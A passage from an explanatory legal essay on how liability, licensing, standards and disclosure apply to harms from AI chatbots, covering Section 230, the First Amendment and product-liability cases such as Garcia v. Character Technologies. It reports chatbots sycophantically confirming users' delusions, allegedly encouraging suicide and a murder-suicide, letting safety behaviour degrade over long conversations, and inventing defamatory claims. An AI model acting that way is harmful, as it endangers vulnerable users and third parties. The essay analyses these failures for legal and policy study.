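# Liability, licensing, standards and disclosure as legal tools against chatbot harms

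## Which harms are at issue, and what are the four instruments?

Liability, licensing, standards and disclosure are the four main legal tools for dealing with harm from AI chatbots. A chatbot here is a deployed AI system that converses with the public. It may be a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or a companion chatbot, which its maker designs or markets to sustain a personal relationship with the user. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, and the provider is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but many firms build chatbots on models that other companies trained.

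In the United States, families of people who died after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI. State governments have also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general announced on a single day in October 2026. The European Union relies more on rules written in advance. The difficulty in both places is open-ended use, in which the user, not the maker, decides how long a conversation lasts and what it is about, whether a recipe or a wish to die.

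### Who gets hurt, and how

In cases of self-harm, the user is the victim. For example, the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine allege in a lawsuit from August 2025 that ChatGPT helped their son towards suicide. Ayanian reviews this suit and others in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

Reinforced delusion develops more slowly. The chatbot affirms a false belief, the user returns with more of it, and the belief grows stronger. The title of CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* refers to one such user. The press uses the term "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) instead uses "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use, because nobody has yet established that the chatbot causes them.

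Violence against third parties can injure people who never used the chatbot, and so never accepted its terms of service or saw its warnings. A lawsuit filed in December 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg to kill his mother and then himself.

Bad medical advice and false statements about people are older complaints. Ayanian repeats an example of each from the security vendor Enkrypt AI. In the first, a health non-profit shut down its eating-disorder support chatbot after users found it giving dieting tips to a person with anorexia. In the second, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery.

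These groups overlap. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, note that some delusional conversations preceded psychiatric hospitalisation, suicide or violence. The harms also differ in form, which matters for law. A false claim about a mayor fits in one sentence, which a lawyer can show a judge. A delusion may grow over hundreds of messages, and as *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out, each reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole shows a person's mental state deteriorating.

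### How many people

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from them. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

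Later company publications have updated the number of users but not the shares in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, and by September the company claimed over a billion. If the old shares still held, a billion weekly users would include some 1.5 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, and it has since replaced the models. The figures it released in October 2026 measure time spent instead of distress. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% chat for over three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average is not very reassuring, because problems tend to occur in long sessions.

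Counts like these have several weaknesses. OpenAI detects the conversations automatically and concedes that a useful detector for something so rare will produce false alarms. In a hypothetical example, if 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, more than the number of real cases. The detector also misses people who hide their distress. The categories overlap, so adding them up counts some users twice.

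Above all, the shares describe what users write, not what the chatbot did to them, so they do not show how many people were harmed. City AM's *ChatGPT* asks whether people fall into crisis because of AI or turn to it when already in crisis, and a weekly percentage cannot separate the two. The estimates also exclude bad medical advice, false statements and violence against others. They do establish that a great many vulnerable people talk to ChatGPT, which is enough to make its behaviour towards them a matter of public concern.

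### Where a reply comes from

A language model generates text one fragment at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment based on all the text so far, and the software selects one, usually with some randomness. This process repeats until the reply is complete. Four things affect those probabilities.

The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text and then adjusts it, partly by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. People like agreement, and *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) connects this adjustment to sycophancy, the tendency of models to accept the user's framing uncritically. A small change in training reaches every user at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a company that adjusted its product and inadvertently destabilised some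 of its users.

The provider also places hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, ahead of the conversation. These can change a chatbot's manner without changing the model. One example is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a bundle of settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort messages by type or risk), with no separate model.

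Stored memory carries information over from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a form of it called "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier warning signs. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

Finally, the chatbot's input contains the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it agreed at message 40 that the user has a divine mission, it computes message 41 partly from that agreement.

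Other safeguards operate outside the model. Classifiers block some replies before the user sees them, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Human reviewers play only a small part. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which its systems had detected a user planning to harm others, and that the team might refer an imminent threat to the police. At that time the company did not refer self-harm cases, for privacy reasons. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the volume.

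Nobody at the company wrote the chatbot's harmful sentence, and almost certainly nobody there read it before the user did. But the company chose the chatbot's training, hidden instructions, memory and filter thresholds. Much of the legal argument is about which of these two facts should count for more.

The same design makes a harmful reply hard to reproduce. Moore and colleagues took real conversations in which chatbots had encouraged delusions, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and sent the same messages to GPT-4o again. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's false belief, appeared in 86.2% of the scored replies in the original transcripts and 50.3% in the rerun. The researchers suggest that the original deployment may have included system prompts, memory or a slightly different version of the model that their test lacked. Part of the gap is an artefact of selection, because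 they chose those conversations for their harmful replies.

### Why long conversations are different

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness that now figures in much of the litigation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation gets longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In the company's own example, the chatbot responds to the first mention of suicide by recommending a crisis line, as it should, yet much later in the same exchange it may produce a reply that its safeguards are supposed to prevent. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has also spoken publicly about the difficulty of maintaining safety over a whole conversation.

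Part of the explanation is that filters look for crude danger words, which are easy to catch. Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, argue that the real danger is that the model gradually crosses boundaries as it offers comfort and empathy, and that tests of a single message and reply cannot reveal this.

DelusionEval measures the effect using transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Each model answered the user's latest message in a real exchange of up to 20 messages, and another model scored the answer. Each model then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Even with bad behaviour in the chatbot's earlier replies held constant, a further 100 messages raised delusional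 behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the discouragement of harm by about as much.

Eighteen people is a small sample, and the scoring model matched human judgement only about 78% of the time. Replaying old transcripts can also put a model in a conversation it would never have reached by itself. But the transcripts record real conversations, which is rare in this field.

Aquilina and colleagues instead used simulated users, in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each, to compare plain distress with distress that involved a delusion. With plain distress, all six models tested almost never confirmed a false belief. When a delusion was involved, three smaller open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) confirmed a false belief in 53% to 61% of turns and a larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, in 41%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 5%. This wide gap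 suggests that the failure depends greatly on what the developer does and is not simply inherent to chatbots. But 16 turns is a short conversation, and the study doesn't show whether the low rates would hold over hundreds of messages.

OpenAI reports progress in making its models safer in long conversations. In October 2025 it said its latest models were over 95% reliable in challenging long conversations about self-harm and suicide. In May 2026 it announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. The two announcements must rest on different tests, since a rate already above 95% cannot rise by half. OpenAI built both tests itself from deliberately hard cases, and neither result shows how often the models fail in ordinary use.

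### Who might answer for it

At least seven parties have some hand in a harmful conversation, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Developer | How to train the model, which behaviour to reward, when to release it |
| Provider | Hidden instructions, memory, filters, age checks, crisis features |
| Business customer | Whether to put someone else's chatbot to a sensitive use, and with what added instructions |
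| Creator of a character | The personality and backstory that a companion chatbot acts out |
| App store | Whether to list the app, and for what ages |
| Parent | Whether a child has an account, and which controls to switch on |
| User | The subject, the length, and what to reveal or hide |

The eating-disorder non-profit was a business customer in this sense if it got its chatbot from another firm. App stores are involved only indirectly in the state lawsuits. The attorneys general say the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app helped make it look safer than it was.

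Parents can act only on what reaches them. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, testers raised suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and no alert went to the parent. OpenAI disputes the finding. Its reply, carried by Reuters and summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), is that linking two accounts can take hours to take effect, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. The testers answer that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, parents who have just switched on the controls may wrongly believe for several hours that the alerts are working.

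Users are the hardest to classify. Some deliberately persuade a model to break its rules over many sessions. Others are children or are losing touch with reality, and the law normally expects less care from them than from a healthy adult.

### The four instruments

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm already done. The injured person, their family or sometimes a state enforces it by suing.

A licence is official permission that a company or person must get before offering a product or performing a service. A public agency or professional board grants it, and can refuse or revoke it.

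A standard is a stated level of safety or a required safeguard that someone can check a chatbot or its provider against. It can apply both before release and while the chatbot is in use. Depending on who adopts the standard, the enforcer may be a regulator, an auditor, a business customer through its contract, or a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

Disclosure is a duty to tell users, regulators or the public specified facts about a chatbot, for instance that it is a machine or how its provider handles users in crisis. The duty may apply before use, during a conversation or after an incident. Regulators and state attorneys general usually enforce it.

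One case can involve more than one of these instruments. The eight state complaints of October 2026 are lawsuits over harm, but their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims to the public.

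## Can a company be sued for what its chatbot says?

Anyone can file a lawsuit, but in the United States a company can ask the judge to dismiss it before anyone hears the evidence. The judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. If it would not, the case ends without the plaintiff seeing the company's internal documents or a jury reading the chatbot conversation.

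Chatbot companies have two defences that could end a case this early. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and it limits private lawsuits as well as legislation because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power against that speech.

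The two defences are awkward to combine, because a company has to argue that its chatbot's words came from somebody else to use Section 230, but that they are its own to claim free speech in its own right.

### What Section 230 protects

Before 1996, an online service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed, so the safest policy was to remove nothing. Congress wanted to end that incentive, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The statute's main sentence bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider." If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

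The Ninth Circuit set out the usual test in Barnes v. Yahoo (2009). A defendant gets the protection only if it meets all three conditions:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or app.
2. The plaintiff's claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Another information content provider supplied that information.

In Barnes, the second condition determined which claim could proceed. A woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo, and she said an employee had promised to remove them. The court rejected her claim that Yahoo was careless in leaving the profiles up, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. But it let her sue over the promise, because a promise can bind anyone who makes one, publisher or not. Similar reasoning helps the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026, since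 their main complaint is about what the company itself told the public.

For chatbots, the third condition causes the most trouble. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the content. A very broad reading of "development" could cover almost any website that helps people to post, so the Ninth Circuit narrowed the term in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). The flatmate-finding site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. The court held that the site had helped to develop that part of the profiles, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but was not responsible for what users wrote in an open comments box.

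Under the material contribution test, a service loses its protection if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Providing a neutral tool that someone else misuses is not enough to lose it.

### Whose words are they?

The simplest argument against protecting chatbots under Section 230 is that no user or website wrote the reply. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner observes that disputed content on social media is often a user's post, image or video, whereas a language model generates its own output. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI?* (2026) that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover chatbot makers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but his remark is not legally binding.

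A company can argue that the user's input was the decisive cause of the chatbot's output. In the same Reason article, the law professor Jess Miers says it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and "the user deliberately circumvents them." Another law professor, Eric Goldman, has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators.

But co-creation doesn't obviously help the company. The definition of an information content provider covers anyone responsible "in part", so a reply can have two providers, and the company may be one of them. The user's conduct still matters, but mainly to whether the company was at fault and caused the harm, which are issues for later in a case, after the evidence has been gathered.

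User-made characters give the company a better argument against liability, because someone outside the company helped create them. The leading chatbot case involves Character.AI, a companion chatbot app with many such characters. Megan Garcia sued its operator, Character Technologies, after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had talked for months with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*. According to the order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), she alleges that a user who creates a character enters a name, a description and a definition, but that the character relies mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, the company's model generates nearly all the dialogue from the user's short brief.

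The last version of the argument is that a model merely remixes its training data, which other people wrote. A contributor to the Daily Journal says this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The contributor also borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words they have come across, and that doesn't excuse them from libel. Outside AI, at least one court has treated a compilation of other people's data as the compiler's own content. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman describes the ruling, which went against the data company LiveRamp over dossiers about people that it offered for sale. He dislikes the court's reasoning, especially the idea that a company loses protection by "shaping" content.

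The argument for protection is strongest where a chatbot only passes something on, for example by quoting a libellous web page word for word at the user's request. It is much weaker for harms that develop over long conversations. If a user brings a delusion and the chatbot confirms it, the lawsuit will be about the confirmation, which came from the chatbot rather than the user. Under the material contribution test, that confirmation looks like a contribution to what makes the reply harmful.

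Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects companies from claims over what their chatbots say. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the protection from claims about generative AI, but it did not become law. Fortune (2025) reported that legal experts thought it unclear, and in some cases unlikely, that the existing statute covers AI output. An amendment might therefore remove a defence that companies do not have. Families would still have to prove the rest of their case, and companies could still raise First Amendment defences.

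### Suing over the design instead

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid the argument about authorship by suing over a product's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The app had a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video, and the parents alleged that many users believed they would get a reward for going over 100 miles per hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply because Snap had built the filter itself and the claim rested on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product. That duty is separate from publishing and would have applied even if nobody had posted the picture.

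In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, instead treated an algorithm's recommendation as the platform's own expression. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting it. Because another user had made the video, TikTok would probably have won under older decisions such as Force v. Facebook (2019), in which a federal appeals court in New York protected the algorithms that had suggested terrorist content to users. The Third Circuit relied on Moody v. NetChoice, a Supreme Court decision from a few weeks earlier, which had described a platform's selection of other people's posts as expressive activity of its own. By that reasoning, text composed by a company's chatbot should count even more easily as the company's own speech.

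State courts are moving in the same direction. In a 2026 case about Instagram, the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously allowed claims over "Meta's own conduct" to proceed, meaning its design of the platform and its alleged deception about safety. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises the court for interpreting Section 230 afresh after more than a thousand earlier decisions.

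For chatbots, the design route suits complaints about missing age checks or about a memory feature that carries a delusion from one conversation to the next. But when the harm came through words, a defendant will object that the "design" claim is really about content. This objection has already had some success in the large group of social media cases behind California v. Meta. The trial judge let most of the claims go ahead, but she found that many of the disputed features were part of publishing other people's posts and called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims before her.

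### Has any court ruled on chatbot output?

Garcia did not decide whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes, although some press reports say a court has already done so. Character Technologies never claimed the protection, as Fortune noted, and the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app is not a product. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, still described the application of Section 230 to newly generated AI output as "an issue of first impression", meaning that no court has yet decided it.

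The nearest decisions concern AI that handles users' posts and advertisements:

| Case | What the software did | Outcome on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan v. X (2024) | Moderated users' posts | Protection applied |
| Forrest v. Meta (2024) | Helped to assemble advertisements | Undecided: depends on the facts |
| Bouck v. Meta (2026) | Helped to generate advertisements | Undecided: depends on the facts |
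| Walters v. OpenAI (2025) | ChatGPT made a false statement about a man | OpenAI did not raise it |
| Garcia (2025) | Companion chatbot talked with a child | The company did not raise it |

Bouck comes closest, because the federal court in California accepted that a platform's generative tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful advertisements. However, Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and that no other court has to follow the decision. Jonathan Blavin, who represented Character Technologies in Garcia, co-wrote an article that describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI when a defendant asks for dismissal. His firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson, summarised the article in *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

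Both sides have had reasons to avoid Section 230. Plaintiffs base their claims on design to keep the statute out of the case. Companies have more to lose from a bad precedent than from one case. In Walters, ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, and OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI saw no point in risking a broader defeat when it could win without mentioning Section 230.

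Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of the statute. It would be a good test because someone other than xAI supplied the photographs, but Grok allegedly made the new images.

### A defence that works only at the end

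Even if Section 230 covers some chatbot output, a company may have to wait years to benefit from it because of the Ninth Circuit's decision in California v. Meta (No. 24-7032) on 10 August 2026.

The case came out of thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook, Instagram and other platforms harm young people. Meta asked the trial judge to dismiss many of the claims under Section 230, largely lost, and appealed immediately. Federal courts normally allow an appeal only after the final judgment. A narrow exception covers a ruling that conclusively settles an important issue separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively correct later. Meta argued that it met the exception because Section 230 gave it a right not to face trial.

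The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, which only prevents a defendant from losing at the end, rather than immunity from suit, which frees a defendant from the whole process. An appeals court can still apply that defence after a trial, so there is no need for an early appeal. Meta pointed to the words "No cause of action may be brought", but the judges read them as part of a rule about preemption, by which the federal statute displaces inconsistent state law. They added that Congress has granted immunity from suit in plain terms in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have squarely addressed the point, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

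The judges ruled only on what happens when a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case at the start. Trial judges can still dismiss weak cases at that stage. The judges did not decide whether Section 230 protects any particular feature of Instagram.

Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that small forums and community websites cannot afford years of litigation, even in cases they would eventually win, and will delete users' posts to avoid it. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) also accuses the judges of ignoring Roommates.com, where the court wrote that the statute protects websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles." She has a point, because the new opinion cites Roommates.com several times but never addresses that passage. The judges' general answer is that earlier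 judges used the word "immunity" loosely and never had to decide whether a company could appeal early.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same complaint, quoting another line from Roommates.com, the court's warning against "death by ten thousand duck-bites." Techdirt argues that the statute's entire value is early dismissal, because the threat of legal costs is enough to make a website remove lawful speech. The privacy group EPIC, which had supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the ruling.

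The criticism is weaker for chatbots because its best example is a small website that hosts strangers' posts, whereas a chatbot company generates the text itself. But a small business that adds someone else's chatbot to its website could face the same costs as a forum.

The ruling also governs only federal courts in nine western states, though these include the home states of most large AI companies. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court, where state rules on appeals apply. Massachusetts allowed Meta an early appeal on Section 230, which Meta lost. A federal trial judge can also still permit an early appeal, though Meta requested this without success in an earlier part of the same litigation.

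### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment. Its lawyers cited earlier cases in which families blamed a suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song or on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference", they wrote in a filing that Courthouse News quoted.

In her order of 21 May 2025 (case 6:24-cv-01903), Judge Anne Conway allowed Character.AI to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. The company therefore did not have to claim that it was the speaker. She compared it to a beer seller in a 1976 Supreme Court case, who could challenge a law on behalf of the young men it stopped from buying beer. This reasoning also offers companies a way to avoid the conflict with Section 230, because they can defend users' right to read the words without claiming to have written them.

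Judge Conway then asked whether the output was speech at all. The defendants had compared Character.AI's characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011 because games communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot. Conway replied that the defendants had not explained how the two were alike. She wanted them to explain what a language model expresses, and wrote that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

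Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, which contrasted two ways of removing posts from a website. In one, people at the company decide which views to exclude, and an algorithm carries out their choice. In the other, the owners tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave the tool to determine what that means. Barrett doubted that a human had made an expressive choice in the second case. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage."

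Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had said language models are not speech. She declined to dismiss the case because the defendants had not made their speech argument well enough, and she left them free to try again. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, imagines the defence lawyers reading the words "at this stage" as an invitation to do so. The product claims went ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design, and the parties settled before any appeals court could review the order.

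### The free-speech objection

The best criticism of the order concerns its effects beyond this one company. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway started from the wrong presumption, overlooked many of the people whose rights are at stake, and did not consider the consequences of placing AI output entirely outside the First Amendment. FIRE warns that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) also supported an immediate appeal.

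If a chatbot's output is not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticise the governor, and the First Amendment would provide no obvious defence. That would be a serious loss of freedom, because hundreds of millions of people now get information from chatbots. The objection does not depend on whether a machine can mean anything, since readers have an interest in a political argument whether or not a person composed it. The critics seem to be right on this point, and a flat rule that chatbot output is never speech would be hard to defend.

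The families can accept all of this and still have a case, because people regularly sue over words, as in libel and fraud. In Walters, the Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to a false statement by ChatGPT. OpenAI won because its warnings meant that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and because its work on reducing errors counted against a finding of fault. So even if output is speech, a court must still ask what kind of speech it is and what the plaintiff is complaining about.

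The old cases about songs and games also differ from a chatbot conversation. Osbourne recorded one song for everyone without knowing who was listening, while a chatbot composes each reply for one person, who may already have told it about wanting to die. A rule that the company must act on such a warning need not suppress any idea, so it is more like a counsellor's duty than the censorship of a record.

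But the free-speech defence remains strong where the complaint is only that a chatbot expressed a dangerous thought. Under a Supreme Court test from 1969, the state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker aims to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot has no aims that a court could readily establish, and nobody at the company chose its words. Companies will therefore say that the test protects them, while plaintiffs will say that it was made for human speakers and does not fit chatbots. A user's youth will not settle the argument either, since the Court struck down a law restricting sales to children in the 2011 video game decision.

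A widow is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow responds that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

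### A German court's answer

In LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, a regional court in Munich ruled on authorship, an issue that American courts have avoided. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. In January 2026, a search for a publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The model had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but finds the legal theory much more unusual.

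Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and so had to act only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. German courts apply that rule to ordinary search results, and EU law has a similar protection for companies that host other people's content. The court rejected the comparison on 28 May 2026 and held that the overviews were Google's own statements. PPC Land (2026) identifies three grounds in the judgment:

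- The overview put the material into its own words and its own structure.
- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Victims would otherwise have no remedy, because the owners of those pages had never made the false statement.

The German court's second ground is similar to the reply to the remix argument. The court also noted that only Google could influence the algorithms and that Google could have checked the overview against its sources.

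If a summary of other people's web pages is the company's own statement, then a companion chatbot's declaration of love must be too. But this was an interim decision by a lower court, and it involved a short text about a third party. The publishers did not win damages, only an injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law does not require proof of fault for such an injunction, so the judgment does not show what a bereaved family would have to prove to get compensation.

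The courts in Germany and Georgia also disagreed about how much a company can expect of its readers. OpenAI's warnings helped it win in Walters. In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that the overview was a complete statement with no hint that it might be unreliable, and that users' ability to check a false claim does not excuse it. They added that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check every link.

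The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained in February and Google had still not checked. A duty that starts with a complaint makes sense for a search summary, which may appear again for the next person who types the same words. It would do little for someone in a private chatbot conversation, because only that person could complain, and they may be losing touch with reality.

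## Is a chatbot a product, and when is its design defective?

A plaintiff who overcomes the Section 230 and First Amendment defenses still needs a legal basis for holding the company liable. Most families suing chatbot companies rely on product liability, the law that covers injuries from defective goods such as exploding bottles and cars with bad brakes. The companies argue that a chatbot is not a product.

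### Why the label matters

Strict liability applies only to products. If a defective product injures someone, its maker must pay even if it took every possible care. A person who sells a service, such as a doctor or an accountant, is normally liable only for negligence, so the victim has to prove carelessness. A person who publishes ideas often owes nothing to a reader who acts on them.

Calling a chatbot a product also allows more companies to be sued, because product liability can reach a company that supplied a component. Rinkerman (2026) notes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that the judge in Garcia let a claim proceed against Google as a component supplier. The plaintiff had alleged that Character.AI was built on Google's technology and that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating it.

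Plaintiffs usually argue both strict liability and negligence. Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint addressed to a San Francisco court, alleges negligence as well as strict liability for design defect and failure to warn. So do the eight lawsuits described in the petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

A product claim can be harder to win because it may require a physical injury. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). Three of the eight plaintiffs in the California petition are alive and allege psychological harm. New York law does not bind California courts, but a similar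 rule would disadvantage people whose chatbot use ended in delusion rather than bodily injury.

### Books, charts and apps

The leading case on whether ideas are products is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1991. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. The judges said that the physical book was a product but the ideas and expression in it were not, and they feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

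The mushroom pickers had cited earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. They also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result its makers designed it to give. A chatbot could be classed either way, because it conveys information in words, as the encyclopedia did, but people also use it as a tool that computes a fresh answer.

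In Garcia, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida similarly distinguished defects in the Character.AI app from the ideas it conveys. Judge Conway relied on a Florida ruling about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it conveyed.

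Conway found that Garcia's lawsuit complained about both the app's content and its design. The complaints about content included sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The complaints about design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

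The judge decided that Character.AI was a product, but only for claims about its design and only on the assumption that the allegations were true. The case settled before anyone tested those allegations. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the court agreed Character.AI was a product, while Arnold & Porter describe the question as still open.

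The judge's reasoning is weak where she states that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the alleged design defects. The ideas in a violent video game also reach the player only through designed software, yet she accepted that courts do not treat those ideas as a product. Lyft's app could have distracted the driver regardless of what it displayed, but Sewell Setzer's alleged injury depended on what the characters wrote to him.

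A more useful test might be whether the company could fix the alleged defect without deciding which ideas the chatbot may express. Adding an age check or a switch that turns memory off would easily pass. A rule against flattery is a harder case because flattery consists of words, but the rule could apply equally to every opinion a user holds.

### OpenAI's argument that it sells a service

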